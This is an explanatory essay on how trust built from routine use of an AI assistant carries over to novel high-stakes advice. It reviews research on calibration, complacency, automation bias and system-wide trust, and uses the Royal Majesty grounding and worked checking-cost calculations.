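# Spillover of trust from routine AI use to novel high-stakes advice

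## What it means for trust in an adviser to be calibrated

Trust spills over when a person's experience with a system on one task changes how much they trust it on another. Good experience can raise trust on other tasks, and bad experience can lower it. The topic belongs to research on how people use automation, which developed around aircraft, ships and process plants and now also covers AI assistants. An autopilot does a few things, but an AI assistant may both correct a letter and recommend a course of action, so experience with it could mislead people on many more tasks.

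Suppose a government official has used an AI assistant for 300 routine briefings. It summarizes reports, pulls dates and figures from legislation, and lists who holds which position on a bill. She has not noticed an error. Now she asks it whether to approve an irreversible policy, and it recommends approval in the same window and the same confident prose as before.

The 300 briefings make up the assistant's track record, its observed successes and failures on past tasks. Most of these tasks were also checkable, meaning she could find out with acceptable effort whether the answer was right, usually by opening the statute or the report. But the results of the policy decision may take years to appear, and even then she will not see what would have happened if she had rejected the recommendation. How much should 300 good briefings count in favor of the recommendation, and how much will they actually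 influence her?

### Trust, reliance and failures to check

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides one of the definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most often. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goal when they are uncertain and stand to lose something. Reliance is the observable behavior of acting on the system's output. In Lee and See's model, beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behavior, but other factors can interrupt this sequence at any step. For example, an operator may trust the automation but not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

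The official could therefore trust the recommendation but not act on it because her department requires a second opinion, or act on it with little trust because the deadline is in an hour and nobody else is free. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people sometimes have to rely on systems they do not trust highly. People's reports of their trust can also be a poor guide to how much advice influences them. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural experiment whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. If that holds more widely, an official's statement that she would be wary of an AI's policy advice is weak evidence of whether she would follow it.

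Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or leaving it unchecked when checking was worthwhile. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this too is a matter of conduct, so a programmer who accepts insecure code is overrelying on the tool, whatever the programmer feels about it. Measuring overreliance takes more than counting how often people agree with the machine. If the assistant is right 98 times in 100 and the official accepts everything, her results look excellent even though she hasn't shown that she can tell a good answer from a bad one. Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured this ability objectively. Of the 22 they kept from 729 search results, 20 tested novices. There is little evidence on people like the official, who know their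 field and have a long history with one system.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, usually after it has worked well. If the official opened every cited source for the first fifty briefings and now opens none, though some still warrant a look, she is complacent even if all the later briefings are correct. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it, so it shows only when the system gets something wrong. Researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of commission, such as approving a bad policy on the assistant's word, and the second an error of omission, such as overlooking a legal obstacle because the answer never mentioned it.

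Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found complacency where other work competes for the operator's attention, as it does for most officials on most days. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

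Complacency also matters for spillover because it makes the track record less informative. Three hundred briefings without a noticed error may include errors she missed. The fewer briefings she checks, the weaker the record is as evidence of the adviser's reliability, though nothing in her experience will make it seem weaker.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe distrust in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers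 and lost much of the benefit.

A person can be well calibrated at one moment and still respond badly to change, so Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a software update cuts the assistant's accuracy on budget briefings from 98 percent to 80 percent, and over the following months the official's confidence slips from 97 percent to 95. Her resolution is poor because a large change in reliability produced only a small change in her trust. A survey taken before the update could not have shown this, since her confidence was almost exactly right at the time.

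Whether trust spills over depends on its specificity, which is how far it differs between a system's functions, tasks or occasions instead of attaching to the whole system. Lee and See distinguish functional from temporal specificity. When functional specificity is high, a person's trust matches what each function or mode can do. When temporal specificity is high, it responds to changes over time, including changes in the situation that affect how well the automation works. The policy question requires both kinds, because recommending an irreversible choice is a different function from summarizing a report, and the circumstances may be unlike anything in the 300 briefings.

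High specificity is also harder to achieve with an assistant than with older machines. A pilot can learn that one named mode of cockpit automation is less dependable than another, but a chat window doesn't label its functions, so the official has to decide for herself where one ends and the next begins.

A made-up calculation shows how much damage low specificity can do while calibration looks fine. Let the assistant be right on 98 percent of routine briefings and on 60 percent of irreversible policy questions. Over some period the official asks for 300 briefings and puts three policy questions. The assistant's overall accuracy is then

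(300 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.60) / 303 ≈ 0.976.

Suppose she trusts every answer at 97.6 percent, the adviser's overall accuracy. She is then perfectly calibrated on average, because she trusts each of the 300 briefings about 0.4 percentage points too little and each of the 3 policy recommendations about 38 points too much, and these errors cancel. But this average weights every answer equally, even though some wrong answers do more harm than others. If one wrong policy does as much harm as a thousand wrong briefings, the expected harm is 6 units from the briefings (300 × 0.02) and 1,200 from the policies (3 × 0.40 × 1,000). Over 99 percent of the expected harm comes from the three decisions where her trust is badly wrong, yet a test of her overall calibration would detect no problem.

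More experience of the same kind would not help her either. Another 300 good briefings would raise the overall accuracy but leave the policy figure unchanged.

Psychologists also sort trust by its source. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarizes Hoff and Bashir's model, which has three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust. Situational trust depends on the surroundings and on the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from past experience with a system or from the current interaction. The 300 briefings have built up the official's learned trust, but the irreversible decision changes the situation, so she may well feel inclined to rely on the AI because of her past experience and hesitant because of the new circumstances.

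### Two predictions about bootstrapped trust

Bootstrapped trust is trust that someone builds on low-stakes tasks with the aim of relying on the same adviser for higher-stakes ones. The official never planned to do this, but an agency could, by using an assistant for routine work for a year and widening its remit as its record grows. Some published proposals for relying on AI strategic advice follow a similar path. Whether the approach makes sense depends on how a routine record affects trust in the adviser on an unfamiliar kind of decision, and there are two rival predictions about that effect.

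In one case, trust stays tied to the type of decision. The official learns from the briefings only how well the assistant handles briefings, so she trusts it on the policy question about as much as she would have on her first day with it. In the other case, trust generalizes fully, and she applies a single opinion of the assistant to whatever it produces. Researchers call this system-wide trust, which means treating several aids or functions as one unit with one level of reliability.

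Lee and See's account of what trust rests on gives some support both to keeping trust specific to a task and to extending it to new tasks. They distinguish performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on performance is specific to a task, because a system performs well or badly at particular tasks. Trust based on process, they write, is "in the agent and not in the specific actions of the agent", and people often infer process from performance. So if 300 good briefings lead an official to think "this assistant gets its summaries right", her trust should stay limited to summaries. If they lead her to think "this assistant is careful", she has drawn a conclusion about its character, which would also apply to its policy advice.

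General-purpose systems may encourage people to extend their trust from one domain to all others. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the versatility of language models can foster "an illusion of universal competence" that hides how much their competence varies across domains. This is a plausible reason to expect such broad generalization, but it is based on the characteristics of the models, not on measurements of how much people's trust changed.

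Both predictions are a problem for bootstrapping. If trust is fully specific, the agency's officials will be as wary of policy advice after a year of routine work as they were at the start. If trust generalizes fully, they will trust the assistant's policy advice by the end of the year, whether or not it gives good policy advice.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) provides weak evidence about these predictions but does not test them. In the study, 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages on a user's behalf, and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after each task. Average trust was lowest (3.10) when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, and the students' wish for the agent to ask first was highest for that task (4.65). Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had higher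 stakes, but the students could verify the result, and their trust did not fall in the same way. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate trust by task, not by agent.

The ratings show that the students did not hold one fixed level of trust, but they are weaker evidence about spillover. The students rated how successful the agent seemed, not how reliable it was, so "calibrate" here means only that trust varied. The email task also differed from the others in what the agent was allowed to do, and the students often complained that it had acted without showing them first, whereas the official's assistant only gives advice. Most importantly, nobody varied the students' earlier experience with the agent, which is the experience whose effect a study of spillover needs to measure.

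A proper test of whether trust is specific to a task compares people who face the same new question after different histories. Suppose two officials use the same assistant. One has had 300 briefings without an error, and the other has found errors in 30 of hers. The first puts the chance that a briefing is right at 95 percent and the chance that the policy advice is right at 70 percent. The second puts them at 75 percent and 60 percent. The officials differ by 20 points on briefings and 10 points on policy advice, so half of the difference carried over. The policy gap would be zero if trust were fully specific and 20 points if it generalized fully. Each official trusts the policy advice less than the briefings, so looking at either one alone would suggest that trust is specific and miss this spillover.

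Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, draw much the same contrast. When people start a new task with the same AI system, they may reset their beliefs, or their initial estimate of its accuracy may depend on their final estimate from the previous task. Biswas et al. expect rational users to reset, which seems too strong. If an assistant garbles 30 briefings, its user has some reason to doubt its policy advice, provided both tasks draw on the same ability to read a document correctly. The better standard is warranted spillover, the amount by which performance on one task should change expectations about another, given how the two are related. It could be close to zero for some pairs of tasks and large for others, so a gap of 10 points does not by itself prove that anyone has made a mistake.

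The test also has to record trust and reliance separately. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of work on coding tools, describes a standard model in which trust leads to action only in combination with perceived risk. Both officials might refuse to approve the policy simply because it is irreversible. From their refusals alone, it would seem that trust had not spread beyond the briefings, even if the first official was far more confident than the second that the assistant was right.

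## How uneventful experience reduces checking

Good experience with the assistant first changes how closely the official checks the briefings. In the first weeks she opens the statute behind every figure. She finds nothing wrong, and each check takes five minutes away from other work. By the third month she opens a source only when a figure looks odd. She now misses a wrong date if it looks plausible, so she notices fewer errors even if the assistant makes as many as before. She takes the growing run of briefings without a noticed error as a sign that the assistant is reliable, and she checks even less.

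She can check less and less without ever deciding that the assistant is infallible. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain the decline mainly through attention, which people shift from a task that never seems to need it to tasks that do. How much they shift depends on the person, the situation and the automation, which affect one another over time. When nothing bad follows from a skipped check, the next one is easier to skip. This would also explain why neither expertise nor simple practice cures complacency, since practice with a system that seems to work adds more uneventful experience.

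Reports from aviation fit this account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992, in which people lost track of their situation mainly through failure to monitor. They most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. The analysts counted overreliance on automation separately, and it came up less often. But these were people's own reports, and people may find it easier to notice or admit that they were busy than that they trusted a machine too much.

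### Experiments on missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that automation with constant reliability makes people more likely to miss its failures. They had 40 people work on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

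After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation had variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whether reliability was constant or variable. This means the malfunctions were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they had other tasks to do. Some of the constant-reliability participants had automation that was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability can let attention drift even without a good record.

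Real systems usually fail much less often than this one did. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who were busy with other tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Less than half an hour without incident was enough to make a difference, although applying this result to the official's months of briefings is a large extrapolation.

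*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) cites Bailey and Scerbo's (2007) finding that people who trusted a highly reliable system more monitored it less effectively. The cycle predicts this, but we cannot tell from a correlation whether trust reduced the monitoring or poor monitoring left people with too high an opinion of the system. The 2019 article also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

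These experiments tested whether people notice that automation has missed something. An adviser can also give a wrong answer, and *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure. Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system. Some had a decision aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid.

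While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. When it disappeared, people slowed down and became somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell much further when it was wrong. Users who get no answer know they have to find one themselves, while a wrong answer makes that work seem done. An AI assistant will often answer even questions it can't handle well, so the official is more exposed to wrong answers than to missing ones. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that fluent advice from a language model adds to the danger because it makes working out an alternative seem less necessary.

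Noticing an error should break the cycle, and sometimes people overreact. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and gave its errors too much weight. But others keep relying on the automation as before. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers and could hand the task to an automated system. Students used the system just as much after it failed, and in a follow-up with pilots, a third of the pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing.

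### When checking is worth the cost

Checking less is not always a mistake. If the official still opened every source after 300 good briefings, her department could reasonably ask whether this was the best use of her time. A check pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong answer goes undetected, and c is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that a check always finds the error.

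The official doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the track record. Suppose she starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n correct answers and no wrong ones, she should estimate the probability that the next answer is wrong as 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Her estimate starts at one half and falls with each correct answer.

Now suppose a wrong briefing is 20 times as bad for her as the effort of a check. Before she has any experience, the expected harm a check prevents is 10 times the effort (20 × 1/2). This ratio falls to 2 after 8 successes and to 1 after 18. After 19 it is 20/21, so checking is no longer worth the effort. If she stops checking then, she isn't being careless, as long as the stakes stay the same.

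Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, used this kind of reasoning to object to the complacency research. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so even the best possible schedule will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency, and neither does a decline in monitoring. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* includes this requirement in its definition of complacency, but notes that researchers have often just counted missed or late detections.

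Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then used the model to evaluate how efficiently participants in earlier research had monitored. In the model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model recommended, so Moray's argument is not a full defense of their monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

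This is a serious problem for the simplest reading of the experiments, in which people start out careful and get lazier. It is less of a problem for the claim that uneventful experience leads people to check too little, partly because people who reallocate their attention efficiently should do better work somewhere else. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students monitored an automated system while doing tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency did worse at both monitoring and tracking, so they do not seem to have moved their attention to where it did more good. They may just have been worse at this sort of work in general, since they also reported more everyday lapses of attention.

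More basically, the rule is only as good as the official's estimate of p, which depends on how much she has checked. Suppose she checked the first 50 briefings, found no errors, and checked none of the next 250. If she counts all 300 as correct, she estimates an error rate of 1/302, or 0.33 percent. If she counts only the 50 she checked, her estimate is 1/52, or 1.9 percent, nearly six times as high. If the loss from an error is 100 times the effort of a check, a check is worth a third of the effort on the first estimate and almost twice the effort on the second. So she could follow the rule exactly and still check too little because she counted unchecked briefings as correct.

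The 250 unchecked briefings provide some evidence, because she would notice some errors without checking. If she would notice one in ten, the 250 briefings provide about as much evidence as 25 checked ones. The estimate is then roughly 1/77, or 1.3 percent, and checking is still worthwhile.

Luck can also lead users to stop checking too soon. An assistant that gets one briefing in ten wrong has a 13.5 percent chance of getting the first 19 right (0.9 to the power of 19). If the loss from a missed error is 20 times the effort of a check, about one user in seven would then stop checking this assistant, even though checking would be worthwhile at twice the effort. Once they stop, they will be slow to discover how often it is wrong. The simple rule counts only the error that a check might catch today and leaves out what the user learns about the assistant by checking. If the official includes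 that benefit, she should keep checking an occasional briefing well after the 19th success.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Lee and See use the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overtrust. It is a good test of Moray's defense because investigators recorded which checks the crew made and which others they could have made. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

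The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for one second and began to show two small codes, SOL and DR, on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge. The autopilot went on steering by these positions as if they came from satellites. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west, and nobody on board noticed for about 34 hours (Lee and See give 24). At 10:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

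The officers still checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the autopilot's map. In terms of the checking rule, they incurred c every hour for a check that had no chance of catching this error. The screen that showed the coordinates also displayed the codes SOL and DR. The officers knew what the codes meant, but none of them remembered seeing them.

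The officers also came to rely on a backup alarm as their main sign of trouble. During earlier GPS dropouts, which usually lasted a few minutes, the autopilot had normally sounded a loud warning that the positions did not match. But the alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also doing dead reckoning from the same speed and heading data, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The crew had good evidence that the alarm caught dropouts, but only brief ones.

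Comparing the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, would have revealed the error, since Loran-C gave the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer and the navigator testified that they compared the two from time to time. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks, and that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for 3½ years.

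The checking rule can be used to estimate roughly what such a comparison was worth. If every hour of those 3½ years is counted as a success, about 30,660 in all, the estimated chance of a failure in the next hour is 1 in 30,662. An hourly comparison would then be worth about $228 if every undetected failure led to a $7 million grounding, and more than $2 if only one in a hundred did. The officers were already in the chart room every hour to plot the position, and the Loran-C receiver was there too, so a comparison would have taken seconds. Even with every hour counted as a success, skipping it is hard to defend as an efficient use of attention.

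On the last evening the officers also explained away evidence that took no effort to collect. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, but he did not think he needed to because the GPS showed the ship on course. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Besides failing to look for errors, the officers were now using the automation's output to judge the evidence against it, which is closer to automation bias than to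 complacency.

The NTSB blamed the officers only in part. It also named poor training and several faults in the design of the equipment and the procedures for using it, and thought the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had suited its operators better. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual of cases where "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and had suggested automating the supervision too as the next step.

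The second officer had little of the 3½ years' experience himself. He had joined the ship on May 1, less than six weeks before the grounding, and learned the system by reading the manuals, watching the other officers and using it under their supervision in routine conditions. He seems to have picked up their reliance on the GPS too. Similarly, a new colleague of the official's who sees that nobody opens the sources anymore may never start opening them, despite having no experience of their own with the assistant.

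## How much trust moves from one task to the next

By the time the official asks about the policy, she has mostly stopped checking the briefings and thinks well of the assistant. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues comes closest to showing how much of that opinion she will bring to the new question, because the same people went from task to task with what looks like a single AI assistant.

The participants were 240 American adults, recruited online. They judged whether sentences contained grammar errors, planned a one-day trip and answered questions about pictures, with ten items in each task. The assistant was really a script that gave the right answer to 30 percent of the grammar items, 60 percent of the travel items and 90 percent of the picture questions. The order of the tasks varied so that each came first, second and third equally often.

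Before each task, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would get the next item right. On each item they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. Good performance earned a bonus of up to £3. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and gave a new estimate. The experiment recorded trust (the estimates) separately from reliance (letting the assistant answer).

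People whose estimate of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Taken at face value, about a third of that difference carried over to a different kind of task.

### Carryover or stable optimism

The figure of one third is probably too high, because some people are more optimistic about AI than others. Suppose one participant starts every task with trust at 80 and another at 50, whatever happened before. Ten items at 60 percent accuracy bring the first down to 73 and the second up to 53. On the next task they go back to 80 and 50. The person who finished higher also starts higher, so the slope is positive even though neither of them carried any trust over.

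Biswas and colleagues measured each participant's general tendency to trust automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point went with starting estimates about 8 points higher. Their main statistical model includes a separate baseline for each person, which should remove part of the effect of these differences. The slope is 0.43 in a simpler model without the baselines and 0.30 in the main model. When they compared each participant only with himself or herself, the slope fell to 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

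That last estimate of the slope, by contrast, is probably too low. Someone whose starting estimate on the second task is unusually high will tend to finish that task with a high estimate too. If she then starts the third task at her usual level, her starting estimate has dropped just after her finishing estimate rose, which lowers the slope. With only two transitions per person, the distortion could be large.

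The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better guide. Each participant's previous task was random, so optimists and skeptics should be about equally common among people whose previous assistant was 30 percent accurate and those whose assistant was 90 percent accurate. In a model that leaves out people's earlier beliefs, 10 more points of accuracy on the previous task raised the starting estimate on the next by 0.9 points (standard error 0.23). Going from 30 to 90 percent accuracy would raise it by about 5 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3 to 8).

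Biswas and colleagues give more weight to another model, which includes both accuracy and the finishing belief. In that model the effect of accuracy disappears, and they conclude that subjective impressions carry over rather than objective performance. But accuracy on one task can hardly affect expectations on the next except by changing what people believe about the assistant, so holding that belief constant removes the effect that the simpler model measures.

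The estimate of 5 points has two weaknesses. The assistant always got 30 percent right on grammar and 90 percent on pictures, so the effect of its accuracy can't be separated from the effect of the type of task. The results are also less informative when travel planning came third, because everyone had by then done both grammar and pictures, and only the order differed. If people weigh all their earlier experience equally, the order makes no difference, and that half of the data would show no spillover even if there was some. The true effect of going from 30 to 90 percent could then be about twice as large, or 11 points. If only the latest task matters, 5 points is about right.

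### From a starting estimate to a decision

An inflated starting estimate does less harm if people correct it quickly. To see how quickly they did, Biswas and colleagues first asked participants what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. Someone who starts at 70 and would move to 75 after a right answer or 58 after a wrong one is treating the starting estimate as worth about five observations. Bayes' rule then determines how far each real answer should move the estimate.

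Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Bayesian would. In this example, after ten answers a Bayesian would move two thirds of the way from the starting estimate to the assistant's observed success rate. A person who moves half as far covers one third of the distance, so most of any error in the starting estimate remains after ten rounds of immediate feedback. The official will get no feedback on her policy question before she has to decide, so she can rely only on her starting estimate.

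The estimates also predicted reliance. When a participant's estimate was 10 points higher, the odds of handing the next item to the assistant were about 20 percent higher. At that rate, a 5-point spillover would raise the chance of a handover from 50 percent to a little over 52, and an 11-point spillover would raise it to about 55. After adjusting for opinions of the assistant, people who were more confident in their own ability handed over less. These are correlations, because participants' beliefs were not assigned. The stakes were also very low, since each handover affected only one item in a paid online task.

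For an ordinary user, then, the measured effect on any one decision is small. It could still add up across many users and decisions.

### Confident errors on another type of question

Visible failures seem to carry over more strongly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge a simulated question-answering system that displayed its confidence in each answer. Participants decided whether the answer was right, then bet up to 10 cents on their decision, with the bets serving as a measure of trust. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

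In the basic version, people saw 60 questions. After the first ten, some people saw the system get five in a row confidently wrong. Its confidence scores were informative for the rest of the session, but these people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw those five errors. They also became worse at telling when the system was right.

A further experiment mixed trivia with math questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, so the loss of trust was 56 percent as large on the other type.

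This is much more spillover than in the cleaner estimate from Biswas and colleagues, but differences between the two designs could explain the gap. The trivia and math questions alternated within one short session and used the same confidence display. A person who has seen that display show high confidence in five wrong answers has some reason to doubt it on any subject. People also bet on their own verdict about each answer, so a smaller bet may partly reflect less trust in their own ability to judge the system's answers.

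### System-wide trust

A cockpit has many separate aids, unlike an AI assistant, which is one system with many functions, but a pilot could easily treat those aids as one system. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task by hand. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Keller and Rice found that participants judged the aids together. They seemed to form a single estimate of the whole system's reliability, as the theory of system-wide trust predicts.

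With only two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so people would understandably lump the aids together to some extent. Later experiments made the bad aid a smaller part of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2010 study by Rice and Geels that used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. The study also dropped the second task, so participants had only the gauges to attend to. The bad aid still lowered trust in the good ones. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), participants received information and feedback about each of four aids. This improved their performance, but how often they agreed with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust.

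*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was 70 percent reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. The unreliable aid reduced trust in the other seven, and it did so more when it raised false alarms than when it missed real failures.

Distrust can spread from one device to others even when people only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mishap. Those who read about the mishap also gave lower trust ratings to other devices on the plane, including the autopilot and the landing gear, though they had learned nothing new about those devices. A second survey, of 120 people, used a faulty fuel light in a rental car instead and showed the same pattern. In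 both surveys, the effect was larger among people who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail. Age, income and education did not predict the effect.

Most of these participants had spent an hour or less with the system, or had only read about it, and studies of more experienced people have had different results. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six simulated missions with four drones, and on four of the missions one drone was unreliable. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. A modest drop would be easy to miss with only thirteen pilots, but the result is at least some evidence against treating system-wide trust as a fixed habit.

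Some of the earliest work also found that trust was specific to individual components. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments from the 1990s in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems. When one subsystem failed occasionally, trust in it changed but trust in the others did not. These experiments lasted several days, unlike most later ones. Lopez and colleagues suggest that longer experience may help people tell components apart, while time pressure and extra tasks may make this harder by leaving people little choice but to depend on the whole system.

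Beginners still seem to treat separate aids as if they were one. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. Jackson found that an unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

The official's experience is similar to the pilots', but a drone with its own flight path is easier to single out for blame than one function of a chat assistant.

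### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would trust a system's components more separately if the components seemed like different agents. Eighty-two students used a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of them had one assistant with one voice for every room, while the other half had an assistant with its own name and voice in each room. All four rooms worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living room's reliability dropped to 60 percent for 48 trials, while the other rooms stayed perfect.

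The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of trials on which students used the automation.

| Group and room | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other three rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

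With four voices, trust fell in the living room and did not change significantly elsewhere, as expected if trust is specific to each component. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a change in one component altered opinions of the rest. This is certainly spillover, because the living room's failures seem to have made the other rooms look better by comparison. But distrust did not spread in either group, so the experiment cannot show that separate voices stop it from spreading.

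Learning how good the other rooms were does not seem to explain why the one-voice students raised their ratings. Those rooms never failed, so a rating of 65 was closer to the truth than 46, but students with four voices saw the same 48 perfect trials in those rooms and did not raise their ratings.

Separating the agents by voice changed what students said about their trust, but its effect on their behavior is less certain. Use of the reliable rooms rose by half in the one-voice group and stayed flat in the other, but Lopez and colleagues found that this difference could easily be due to chance.

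### Distrust between separate systems

Distrust can also spread between systems that have nothing in common except being AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on failures in government services, such as allocating benefits. People generalized an AI system's failure to other AI systems more broadly than they generalized a person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a group with similar members.

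Biswas and colleagues summarize two similar results. Richardson and colleagues found that after one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues found that after people saw one AI behave harmfully, their distrust and moral concern spread to AI systems in general. This effect was stronger than the spread to other humans after people saw a human behave the same way. So the official's trust could fall because of a scandal involving an assistant she has never used.

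### What the evidence shows about trust spreading

In nearly all of these studies, a failure such as a bad gauge, a run of confident errors or a faulty benefits system lowers trust somewhere else. The official faces the opposite risk, that a good record makes an untested kind of advice look safer than it is.

Researchers can't assume that trust carries over between tasks as much as distrust does, partly because good experiences often can't raise expectations as far as bad ones can lower them. If a person already expects an assistant to be right 80 percent of the time, a perfect record can raise that estimate by at most 20 percentage points, while a terrible one could lower it by 80. Failures are also more noticeable than uneventful successes, especially to someone who has stopped checking.

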